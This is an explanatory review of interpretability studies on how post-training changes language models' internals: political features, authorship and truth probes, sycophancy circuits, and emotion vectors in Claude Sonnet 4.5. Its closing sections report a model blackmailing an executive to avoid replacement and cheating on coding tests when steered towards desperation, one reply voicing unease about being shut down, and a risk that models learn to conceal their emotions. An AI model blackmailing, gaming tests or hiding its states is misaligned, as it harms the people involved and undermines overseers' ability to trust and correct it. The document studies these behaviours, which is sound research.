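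A feature recorded as zero may also have been weakly present, because the autoencoder sets every feature outside the 64 it selects to zero. Post-training has not removed these features completely, since partisan tweets activate them in the post-trained model. Their labels rest on Tam's own reading of the tweets. For one feature, the label is progressive legislative advocacy in one paper and voting rights and democracy in the other.

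Steering provides more direct evidence. When Tam pushed the activations along single policy features, the base model's text on political subjects moved towards the corresponding side, while the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. The partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models, but this is not further evidence, because the score is h · ω, and adding a fixed vector to the activation h always changes that product by a fixed amount.

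The results in *The Amplifying Mirror* suggest that the causal pathway from partisan structure to text still works under some conditions after post-training, although Tam describes it as severed. Pushing the same post-trained model along the whole partisan direction produced one-sided text, including invented quotations from real public figures. Even with that direction removed, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a criticism of the policy. The pathway seems to be weaker after post-training, and whether it works may depend partly on the format of the prompt.

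The study also can't show which part of training taught the model to sound balanced, because it compares only the first and last versions. Llama 3.1 went through repeated rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developers keep the best for further training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the model family, describes using a reward model to choose them. No stage used reinforcement learning, so the result is not evidence about RLHF or RLVR. The result also comes from one small model, and Tam expects that a model like Grok, which was designed to have a distinctive editorial voice, would differ internally.

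### Questionnaires and open prompts

Many earlier studies found that chat models lean left, which seems to conflict with balanced answers. Tam suggests that the lean may come from the format of the tests. On a forced-choice questionnaire, the model must say whether it agrees that, say, the government should regulate corporations more, and it can't answer "there are arguments on both sides".

Suppose a model gives a balanced answer to an open question about regulation 96% of the time, argues for more regulation 3% of the time and argues against it 1% of the time. If a questionnaire rules out the balanced answer and the other two keep their ratio, the model will agree with a statement favoring more regulation 75% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it will agree every time. The open question and the questionnaire would both give correct results, because the first measures how often the model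 takes a side and the second measures which side it takes when it has to.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that chat models often don't pick an option unless forced to. Ten models were given the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option, but were not required to choose. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 such responses sampled, 95 included a disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides.

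The researchers then told two of the models to take a clear stance in free text. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Where the change affected the economic scale, it was usually from a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one. Forcing a choice removes the balanced answers, and the exact format can also change which side a model takes.

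The left lean also appears without forced choice. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked the same post-trained Llama 3.1 8B to write essays, blog posts and other texts on 212 issues, with no instruction to take a side. At least half of the responses were neutral on 55 issues, favourable on 57, critical on 43 and refusals on one. No category reached half on the other 56. Some of the issues, such as domestic violence, don't call for neutrality. But on 17 of 20 issues with data on US voters, all the models in the study were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

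This result may differ from Tam's because a blog post or a poem invites a point of view more than an unfinished sentence does. The *IssueBench* prompts may also exaggerate the lean. They are fixed templates with a phrase inserted for each issue, and Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that such prompts make a model seem more one-sided than realistic prompts do, especially when the user is neutral. Chalkidis tested other models, so the size of the effect for Llama 3.1 is unknown.

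Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that post-training can add a left lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) classified 11 models' answers, mostly in free text, to statements from two political surveys. The base models' average lean was close to zero, and their instruction-tuned counterparts leaned left in all three families with public weights. The near-zero average doesn't mean the base models were neutral, because one Llama base model leaned moderately left when asked one way and strongly right when asked another, much as Tam's base model argued for different sides on different prompts.

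A questionnaire can also include a neutral option. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values in general, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B gave neutral answers much less often on party politics. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models to support or oppose politicians' social media posts, with "neutral" and "not sure" as alternatives. Llama's share of neutral answers rose from 0% before post-training to 11.4% after it. Most of the models in the main test favoured posts by US Democrats over posts by Republicans. Offering a neutral option was therefore not enough to produce the balance that Tam saw in open answers.

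A model's measured political lean also depends on whether it is asked about general proposals or specific laws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used two forced-choice tests from Switzerland. On a questionnaire of general policy proposals, 66 models tended to agree most with parties of the left. When eight leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 real referendums, using the government's summaries, most agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right.

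These tests all check whether a model takes a stance, but neutrality can also mean treating both sides alike. *Clash of Languages* (2026) follows a method from Anthropic in which a model receives one request from each side of an issue, and a judge compares the two responses for even-handedness, refusals and hedging. A model could do well on this test without sounding balanced if it argued equally forcefully for each side, and it could do badly despite a measured tone if it added more caveats for one side than for the other.

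## Authorship and truth: what models represent and what they answer

Tam's comparison of a probe with Llama 3.1's own answers was hard to interpret because many of the tweets had no political content. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a judgment that is easier to score: whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Every text has one correct label, and the model reads the whole text before it answers, so it doesn't have to recall any facts.

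The test used three collections of German texts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each collection mixed human and AI writing. The students who wrote the human chat messages had never published them, so no model can have memorised them. The six base models, which had between 4 and 12 billion weights, were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B. Laubrock compared each with its final post-trained version, which for Olmo 3 was the Think model.

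The prompt showed a text, asked in German whether a human or an AI had produced it, and ended with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). Laubrock then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words, "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), which gave each text a score:

s = log P(KI) − log P(Mensch)

A positive score favours "AI". Both versions of a model received the same plain prompt, without a chat template, so the differences between them can't come from a template.

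### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of judgment, separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability. Laubrock computed it from the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

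The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUROC of 0.5 (chance) gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUROC of 0.24 gives about −1.

The criterion, c, measures the leaning. If a model answers "AI" for a share H of the AI texts and a share F of the human texts, then

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A model with no bias toward either answer has a c of zero, and a positive c means a bias toward "human". A model that answers "AI" for only 10% of the texts of each kind has a c of about 1.28.

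Suppose two human texts score 1 and 2, while two AI texts score −2 and −1. The model gets all four wrong, and the AUROC is 0. A stronger bias towards "AI" might add 5 to every score. The model would then classify every text as AI and be right half the time, but the AUROC would still be 0, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. So if d′ is below zero by more than chance would explain, features typical of AI texts must be making the model more likely to answer "human".

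### Good probes and poor answers

Laubrock trained probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers, and tested them on texts that were not used in training. The table shows the probes' median d′ next to the average d′ of the models' answers.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
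| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Post-training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of the answers in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ across model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. A fall of that size would lower the AUROC of a model that started at chance from 0.50 to about 0.41. Some models did much worse. The post-trained Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so an AI text scored higher than a human one in only about 24% of pairs.

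A user would hardly notice most of this, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The inverse order was in the probabilities behind that answer. The decline averaged 0.29 across three versions of the prompt, but it varied with the wording, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three.

Three of the model families have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and most of the decline happened during SFT. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero through all later stages. Placing 16 labelled examples in the prompt often helped, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

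In the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. But the students used more of these than the AI systems, which had instructions to sound like friends in a group chat. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate, though the study can't test this.

### Stated base rates

In another test, the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is by AI are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal judge would therefore raise the score s of every text by log 16, or about 2.77.

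The base models raised the log-odds by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, while Olmo 3's shift stayed near 1.2. The largest shift multiplies the odds by about 56,000, when the correct factor would have been 16.

Part of this overreaction reflects a general change in confidence, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme scores to the texts themselves. The shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B also fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. Laubrock tentatively suggests that post-trained models treat a stated share as a hint about the expected answer, when they should combine it with the evidence.

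### What a probe can establish

Most of the information about who wrote a text was in the choice of words, which almost any faithful encoding of the text would preserve. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. Even a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words before any layer has processed them, reached 1.48. The gap between probes and answers therefore doesn't show that the models identify who wrote a text but fail to report it.

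A probe is also trained on a large set of correct labels for the same kind of text, which the model never receives, and the rule it learns may not hold for other kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, the median d′ was −0.46 for the Gemma models, because features that mark AI texts in one collection can mark human texts in another. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a general concept of AI authorship or that it uses the information. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

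Probes can still show whether training rearranged the information. Laubrock trained them on one version of a model and tested them on the other. On activations from the text itself, this switch lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, it lowered d′ by an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Post-training seems to have rearranged the information mainly where the model turns it into an answer. An experimenter would have to change the computation to find out whether that rearrangement causes the worse answers.

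### Stitching two versions of a model

Model stitching runs a prompt through the lower layers of one checkpoint, then passes the activations to another checkpoint, which runs the remaining layers. The two halves fit together because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights. For both OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have 32 layers each, Laubrock stitched the base and SFT checkpoints together and measured d′ on the textbook summaries.

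| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The lower layers determined the result, and the change built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. SFT therefore changed more than the final step from activations to answer. If it had changed only that step, the upper layers would have determined the result.

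Stitched models can also behave in ways that neither source model does. Apertus with eight SFT layers at the bottom did much worse than the full SFT model, so part of its low score must come from the combination itself. On the chat messages, swapping in the base model's lower layers removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but the first eight SFT layers weren't enough to produce it. Stitching is therefore good evidence about which weights carry the difference, but weaker evidence about where the model computes it.

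### Patching activations at chosen positions

A language model computes activations at every position of the prompt, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so information about the text has to reach the answer through the positions that follow it. Activation patching uses this to find where in the prompt a difference between two checkpoints arises. The experimenter runs one checkpoint, the donor, on the prompt and stores its activations after a given layer. The other, the recipient, processes the same prompt up to that layer, where the experimenter replaces its activations at selected positions with the donor's. The recipient then finishes with its own remaining layers, and any change in its answers comes from the replaced activations.

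At layer 16, halfway up the model, replacing the activations of the text had almost no effect. The base version of Apertus kept its d′ of 0.43 when it received the SFT version's activations for the text, but fell to −0.42 when it received those for the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue "Antwort:". The base version's activations at those positions raised the SFT version from −0.04 to 0.41. In OLMo 2, the same exchange lowered the base version from −0.12 to −0.61 and raised the SFT version from −0.50 to 0.04.

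Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 layers, and the results were less clear-cut at the lower ones. The text's activations never mattered in OLMo 2, but in Apertus they carried between a fifth and two thirds of the difference at several layers up to layer 12. In both models, the instruction before the text, which already mentions humans and AI, carried part of the difference. From layer 14 upwards, the difference was at the positions after the text.

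These results are compatible with the stitching results. SFT changed weights in the lower layers, and by the middle of the network the effect of those changes had reached the question's positions in the prompt. But patching those positions also transfers any information from the text that is already stored there, so it can't separate a change in how the model processes the text from a change in how it uses the result.

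### Negated statements

Laubrock's German texts are private, so the study also includes a test that others can repeat on public data. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Post-training mostly helped on this test. The highest d′ the test can record is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
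|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes could separate true statements from false ones in every base model, but four of the models used this information poorly when answering. The two Gemma base models gave a low probability to both answer words, so their figures are less reliable. SFT fixed the problem in Apertus and OLMo 2. Their base models had probably been tracking whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the "not", because a probe trained on statements without negation separated the negated ones with true and false reversed. After SFT, the same kind of probe no longer reversed them.

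On a set of varied facts without negation, post-training changed the answers much less. Most base models already answered nearly as well as their probes did, so post-training had little unused information to bring out.

Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, and patching showed that OLMo 2 and Apertus had achieved it differently. In OLMo 2, replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair to the base model, so the base model's own upper layers could use the new activations. This worked about as well when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement. In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the repair, while activations at the positions after it transferred 96% at layer 10. The idea that post-training changes the readout and not the representation fits Apertus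 fairly well, but not OLMo 2.

### Two thousand labels

The training data may explain why the same kind of training harmed judgments of authorship but repaired judgments of truth. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. These findings fit the idea that training improves the judgments it includes examples of, but they are only a correlation across two data sets.

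Laubrock tested the idea directly in a controlled experiment, training copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and adding about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts to the training data for some copies. One set of judgments was correct, another was random, and a third followed a stereotype, labeling the more formal texts as AI-written regardless of who wrote them. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

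| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts, including texts by AI systems that had written none of the training examples. On the chat messages, the same labels pushed the answers below chance. Probes still separated those messages about as well as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42.

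Laubrock proposes that the training taught the model to rely on features that distinguish AI from human news but indicate the wrong author in chat messages. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the untouched base model and used it to score the chat messages. The scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Scores from a word-frequency classifier trained on the same news correlated at 0.32 with the correctly trained models' answers. The probe's 0.68 correlation is better evidence that the models use these features than a probe's accuracy would be, because the probe predicted which individual messages the models would get wrong.

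The experiment shows that a little training data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the decline in the released models, because the run without added judgments didn't reproduce that decline. That run used only about 2% of the original conversations and trained only a small set of additional weights.

### What persists through post-training

Earlier comparisons mostly found continuity between base and post-trained models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model could also reconstruct the chat model's activations. Most of the features the autoencoder had learned were therefore still in use after post-training.

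Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, in four respects, one of which was factual knowledge. To study it, they patched activations from a true statement into a false one and mapped where this changed the model's true-or-false verdict. The maps for the Llama base and post-trained models were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones.

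A direction for truth also carried over from the base model to the post-trained model. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the Llama base model scored within four percentage points of the post-trained model's own probe, and steering with either direction worked about equally well. The base model's refusal direction, however, had little effect on the post-trained model. Removing it only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 95%, while removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction lowered them to 1%.

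To study confidence, the researchers looked at "entropy neurons", which make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing their order. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain why calibration changes.

Du and colleagues' finding on truth seems to conflict with Laubrock's finding that a truth probe in OLMo 2 and Apertus changed sign on negated statements after SFT. But the tests differ, because Du and colleagues used mostly simple statements and put four solved examples in every prompt. A direction can stay the same for simple statements and still change for negated ones.

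The weights show a similar continuity. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, split each weight matrix W into three parts:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

V and U hold the input and output directions that the matrix connects, and Σ holds the strength of each connection. Instruction tuning and training on another model's reasoning multiplied nearly all the strengths by a common factor and rotated the input and output directions together. This suggests that post-training mostly adjusts structure from pretraining. But in Laubrock's experiment, 2,000 labels were enough to reverse a judgment, so an orderly change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

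### Looking for what is new

The systematic comparison of two models' internals is called model diffing. One of its tools is the crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σ_i z_i d_i,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ_i z_i d_i,chat

Feature i has the same strength z_i in both models but a separate direction in each. If its direction in the base model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

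*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this test often misleads. The usual training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak base-model direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of features. To check, the researchers calculated how much of each supposedly new feature would best reconstruct each model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, these problems affected most of the 3,176 features that had seemed unique to the chat model.

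A crosscoder without that penalty gave more trustworthy results. The features it found only in the chat model included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, and others tied to the chat template's tokens. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reports a related result from exchanging the stored context that later tokens read. Inserting a fine-tuned model's stored context into its base model could transfer the trained behaviour, and the reverse exchange could remove it. According to Laubrock's summary, most of the effect came from the positions of the system prompt and the template.

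Laubrock's prompts had no template, but the difference still ended up after the text, at the question and the answer cue. Template tokens may therefore matter largely because they mark the start of the assistant's task in a chat prompt.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Sycophantic agreement shows in more detail how a readout can go wrong. In sycophantic agreement, a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the user added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". As a control, the researchers stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter.

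They then patched the last position's activations from the original prompt into each changed prompt, one layer at a time. In the prompt with swapped letters, this began to restore the original answer only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the prompt with the stated opinion, it began to do so at around layer 12. The opinion therefore arrives before the model retrieves an answer and influences which one it retrieves.

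A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carry the user's opinion. In a set of prompts where the model always agreed with the user, replacing the output of four heads reduced agreement to 13.5%. The signal seems to point to the user's preferred option without containing the answer, because it had little effect when the researchers moved it to an unrelated question. Asking only "Are you sure?" activates a different set of heads, several of which appear to suppress the model's original answer.

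Most of these heads are already present in the base model. Post-training hardly changed the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads, whose average effect went from 0.117 to 0.118. The average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. That comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest after training. Across all the early heads, each additional unit of effect in the base model corresponded to about 1.33 additional units in the post-trained model.

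Base models' lack of a chat template also complicates such comparisons. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows this in six pairs of base and post-trained models. In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of the models more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. But most base models can barely answer questions in that format, so a wrong suggestion has few correct answers to change. In plain text, which both versions can handle, post-training reduced this tendency in four of the six pairs.

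Ordinary assistant training can still bring the behaviour into chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading suggestion. In chat format, the resulting model gave in to such suggestions at least as often as a model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples.

The researchers also compared OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, before and after RLVR, the last stage of their training. Misleading hints had a stronger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 tests, even though RLVR rewards correct answers. To find the cause, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. These patterns determine how much each position draws on the others. For suggested answers, the swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's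 level. Meta's own chat model, built from the same base model as Tülu 3, was considerably less susceptible to these hints, so the outcome also depends on the training recipe.

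## The composed tone of Claude Sonnet 4.5

An assistant can please users by agreeing with them or by sharing their excitement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often shows little of that excitement. When a user praises it lavishly, it can answer in a subdued and rather blunt way. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues compared this model with its unreleased base version to see how post-training had changed its internal representations of emotion (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

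### Building and reading the emotion vectors

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "calm" to "brooding" and "spiteful". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train their own replacement. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without using the word or its direct synonyms.

The model then read the stories, and the researchers averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. If m_e is the average for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

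v_e = m_e − (1/171) Σ_k m_k

Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main directions in which the activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, because those directions probably reflect something other than emotion.

To read an emotion from an activation vector h, they used the cosine similarity

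cos(v_e, h) = v_e · h / ( |v_e| |h| )

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the comparison with the base model, they took the reading at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In a test with eight prompts, readings at this colon predicted the readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply well (r = 0.87). Readings at the end of the user's message did so less well (r = 0.59).

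A measurement at the colon therefore mostly reflects the tone of the text to come. The researchers found no sign that the vectors track a lasting state, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. The researchers call emotion-like behaviour driven by such representations "functional emotions", and they take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

### What post-training shifted

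Sofroniew and colleagues ran the base and post-trained versions of the model on neutral questions and on challenging or emotionally charged ones. The readings from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the others. Much of the pattern was therefore already there before post-training.

The readings that rose most included brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. Those that fell most included playful, exuberant and enthusiastic, but also spiteful and obstinate. The shift was towards lower valence (less pleasant) and lower arousal (less intense). The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the Assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility, towards "a more measured, contemplative stance".

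An emotion that rose on neutral questions usually rose on challenging ones too, and the two sets of shifts correlated at 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's general tone more than its reactions to particular situations.

But the correlation could be high even if this general change had little to do with emotion. Suppose training had added the same vector d to the activations at the colon for every prompt, perhaps because the colon now marks the start of the Assistant's turn. Each emotion's reading would then shift by an amount that depends mainly on v_e · d, whatever the prompt, so the two sets of shifts would match closely. The better evidence for an emotional change is that the replies changed in the same direction as the readings.

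In one prompt, a user called the model "basically perfect" and the most intelligent, thoughtful and wise AI they had ever met, and asked how it received this. The base model thanked the user for the kind words and replied that it wasn't perfect but was always learning and improving. The post-trained model replied that it didn't think the description was accurate and that "receiving praise like that actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". Its readings were lower than the base model's for happy, excited and jubilant, and higher for vulnerable, uneasy and troubled.

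Another prompt asked how the model felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop serving it. The base model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model gave a more contemplative but less reassuring reply, writing that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The reading for docile was high in both versions, but brooding rose strongly after post-training, while cheerful and self-confident fell.

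These are single replies to prompts on which the readings had changed a lot, so they illustrate the shift but don't show how common it is. The base model already wrote like an assistant in this format, and in the second reply it named Anthropic as its creator. Its pretraining text presumably included dialogues of this kind. The comparison therefore shows how one assistant's manner changed, but gives little evidence about the many other voices a base model can produce.

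### Do the vectors keep their meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from the post-trained model and used them to read both versions. They assumed that the vectors represent the same concepts in the base model, so a different reading reflects a change in when the model uses a concept. This assumption is a weakness, and Tam's comparison of partisan scores in Llama 3.1 had a similar one. Work by Du and colleagues suggests that the assumption holds for some concepts but not others. They found that a truth direction carried over between base and post-trained models, while a refusal direction largely didn't.

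*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides some indirect support. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories following the original study's method, and Hollowell used them to build 171 emotion vectors in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in valence. Their positions along this main direction correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.81 in the original study.

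The second direction matched human ratings of arousal about as well as it had in Claude (0.67 compared with 0.66). But this held only with the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. "Lower arousal" is therefore a less certain description of how post-training changed Claude, although the list of emotions that rose and fell doesn't depend on that description.

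The Gemma results show that pretraining alone can produce much of this geometry. They can't show that Claude's own vectors persisted through post-training, because Gemma and Claude differ in developer, architecture and training data. Hollowell points to more direct evidence in the original study's appendix, where steering Claude's base model along the emotion vectors changed its preferences.

Another challenge concerns what the vectors represent. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much emotion can be decoded without a language model. The test used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order and context. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote from the same prompt.

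The averaged vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the correct emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Even the static vector for the emotion word, without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still use the vocabulary of desperate situations. One of the original study's examples describes a man who has lost his job and faces arrest, and whose wife has left him.

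Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence for an abstract concept of emotion. Some of the original results are harder to explain by vocabulary alone. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell as the dose became dangerous, although only a number in the prompt had changed. The objection also largely doesn't apply to the comparison before and after post-training, because both versions were given the same prompts and averaged word vectors would be identical for both. A higher reading for "gloomy" might mean only that the model is about to use words common in gloomy stories, but that would still be a change of tone.

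Readings at a single token can also mislead. Hollowell searched ordinary text for the token that activated each of Gemma's vectors most strongly. For just over half of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a function word or a space. This happened even more often with random directions, so part of it has nothing to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues' main comparison also relies on a punctuation mark, the colon, so their check against the text of the replies is important.

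### Steering towards desperation and calm

The steering results are the best evidence that the vectors matter, and neither Barenholtz nor Hollowell tests them. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs of activities, and Sofroniew and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%.

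Two further experiments tested for misconduct. In the first, the model played a company's email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. In the second, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. It could cheat by using a formula that passed the tests but worked only for evenly spaced numbers. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical length of an activation vector.

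| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

The results for cheating were similar across seven coding tasks with impossible requirements. The average rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering went from strongly against desperation to strongly towards it. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed a related pattern without any steering. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, readings for desperation climbed as the model repeatedly failed a task and dropped once it had cheated.

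Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained the role of coincidence and suggested a test. Adding the loving vector made it encourage the user to see the paintings as a gift, while reducing calm made it swear and tell the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recommend a balance, like that of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly.

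These experiments changed one vector at a time. They show that emotion vectors can affect conduct, but not that the particular mix produced by post-training, with more brooding and less playfulness, makes the model's replies more measured or misconduct less likely. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards either happy or sad lowered the rate, while steering away from nervous raised it, so it would be hard to predict a model's conduct from how pleasant or unpleasant its readings are overall.

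### Suppression or concealment?

The steered model's tone did not reliably show what was influencing its behavior. Reducing calm produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." in its reasoning on the coding task. When desperation was added instead, the model cheated just as often, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the reasoning in the desperation case as composed and methodical.

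Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that training a model to sound calm by penalising expressions of negative emotion might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. The habit could then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, much as training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model misbehave more widely.

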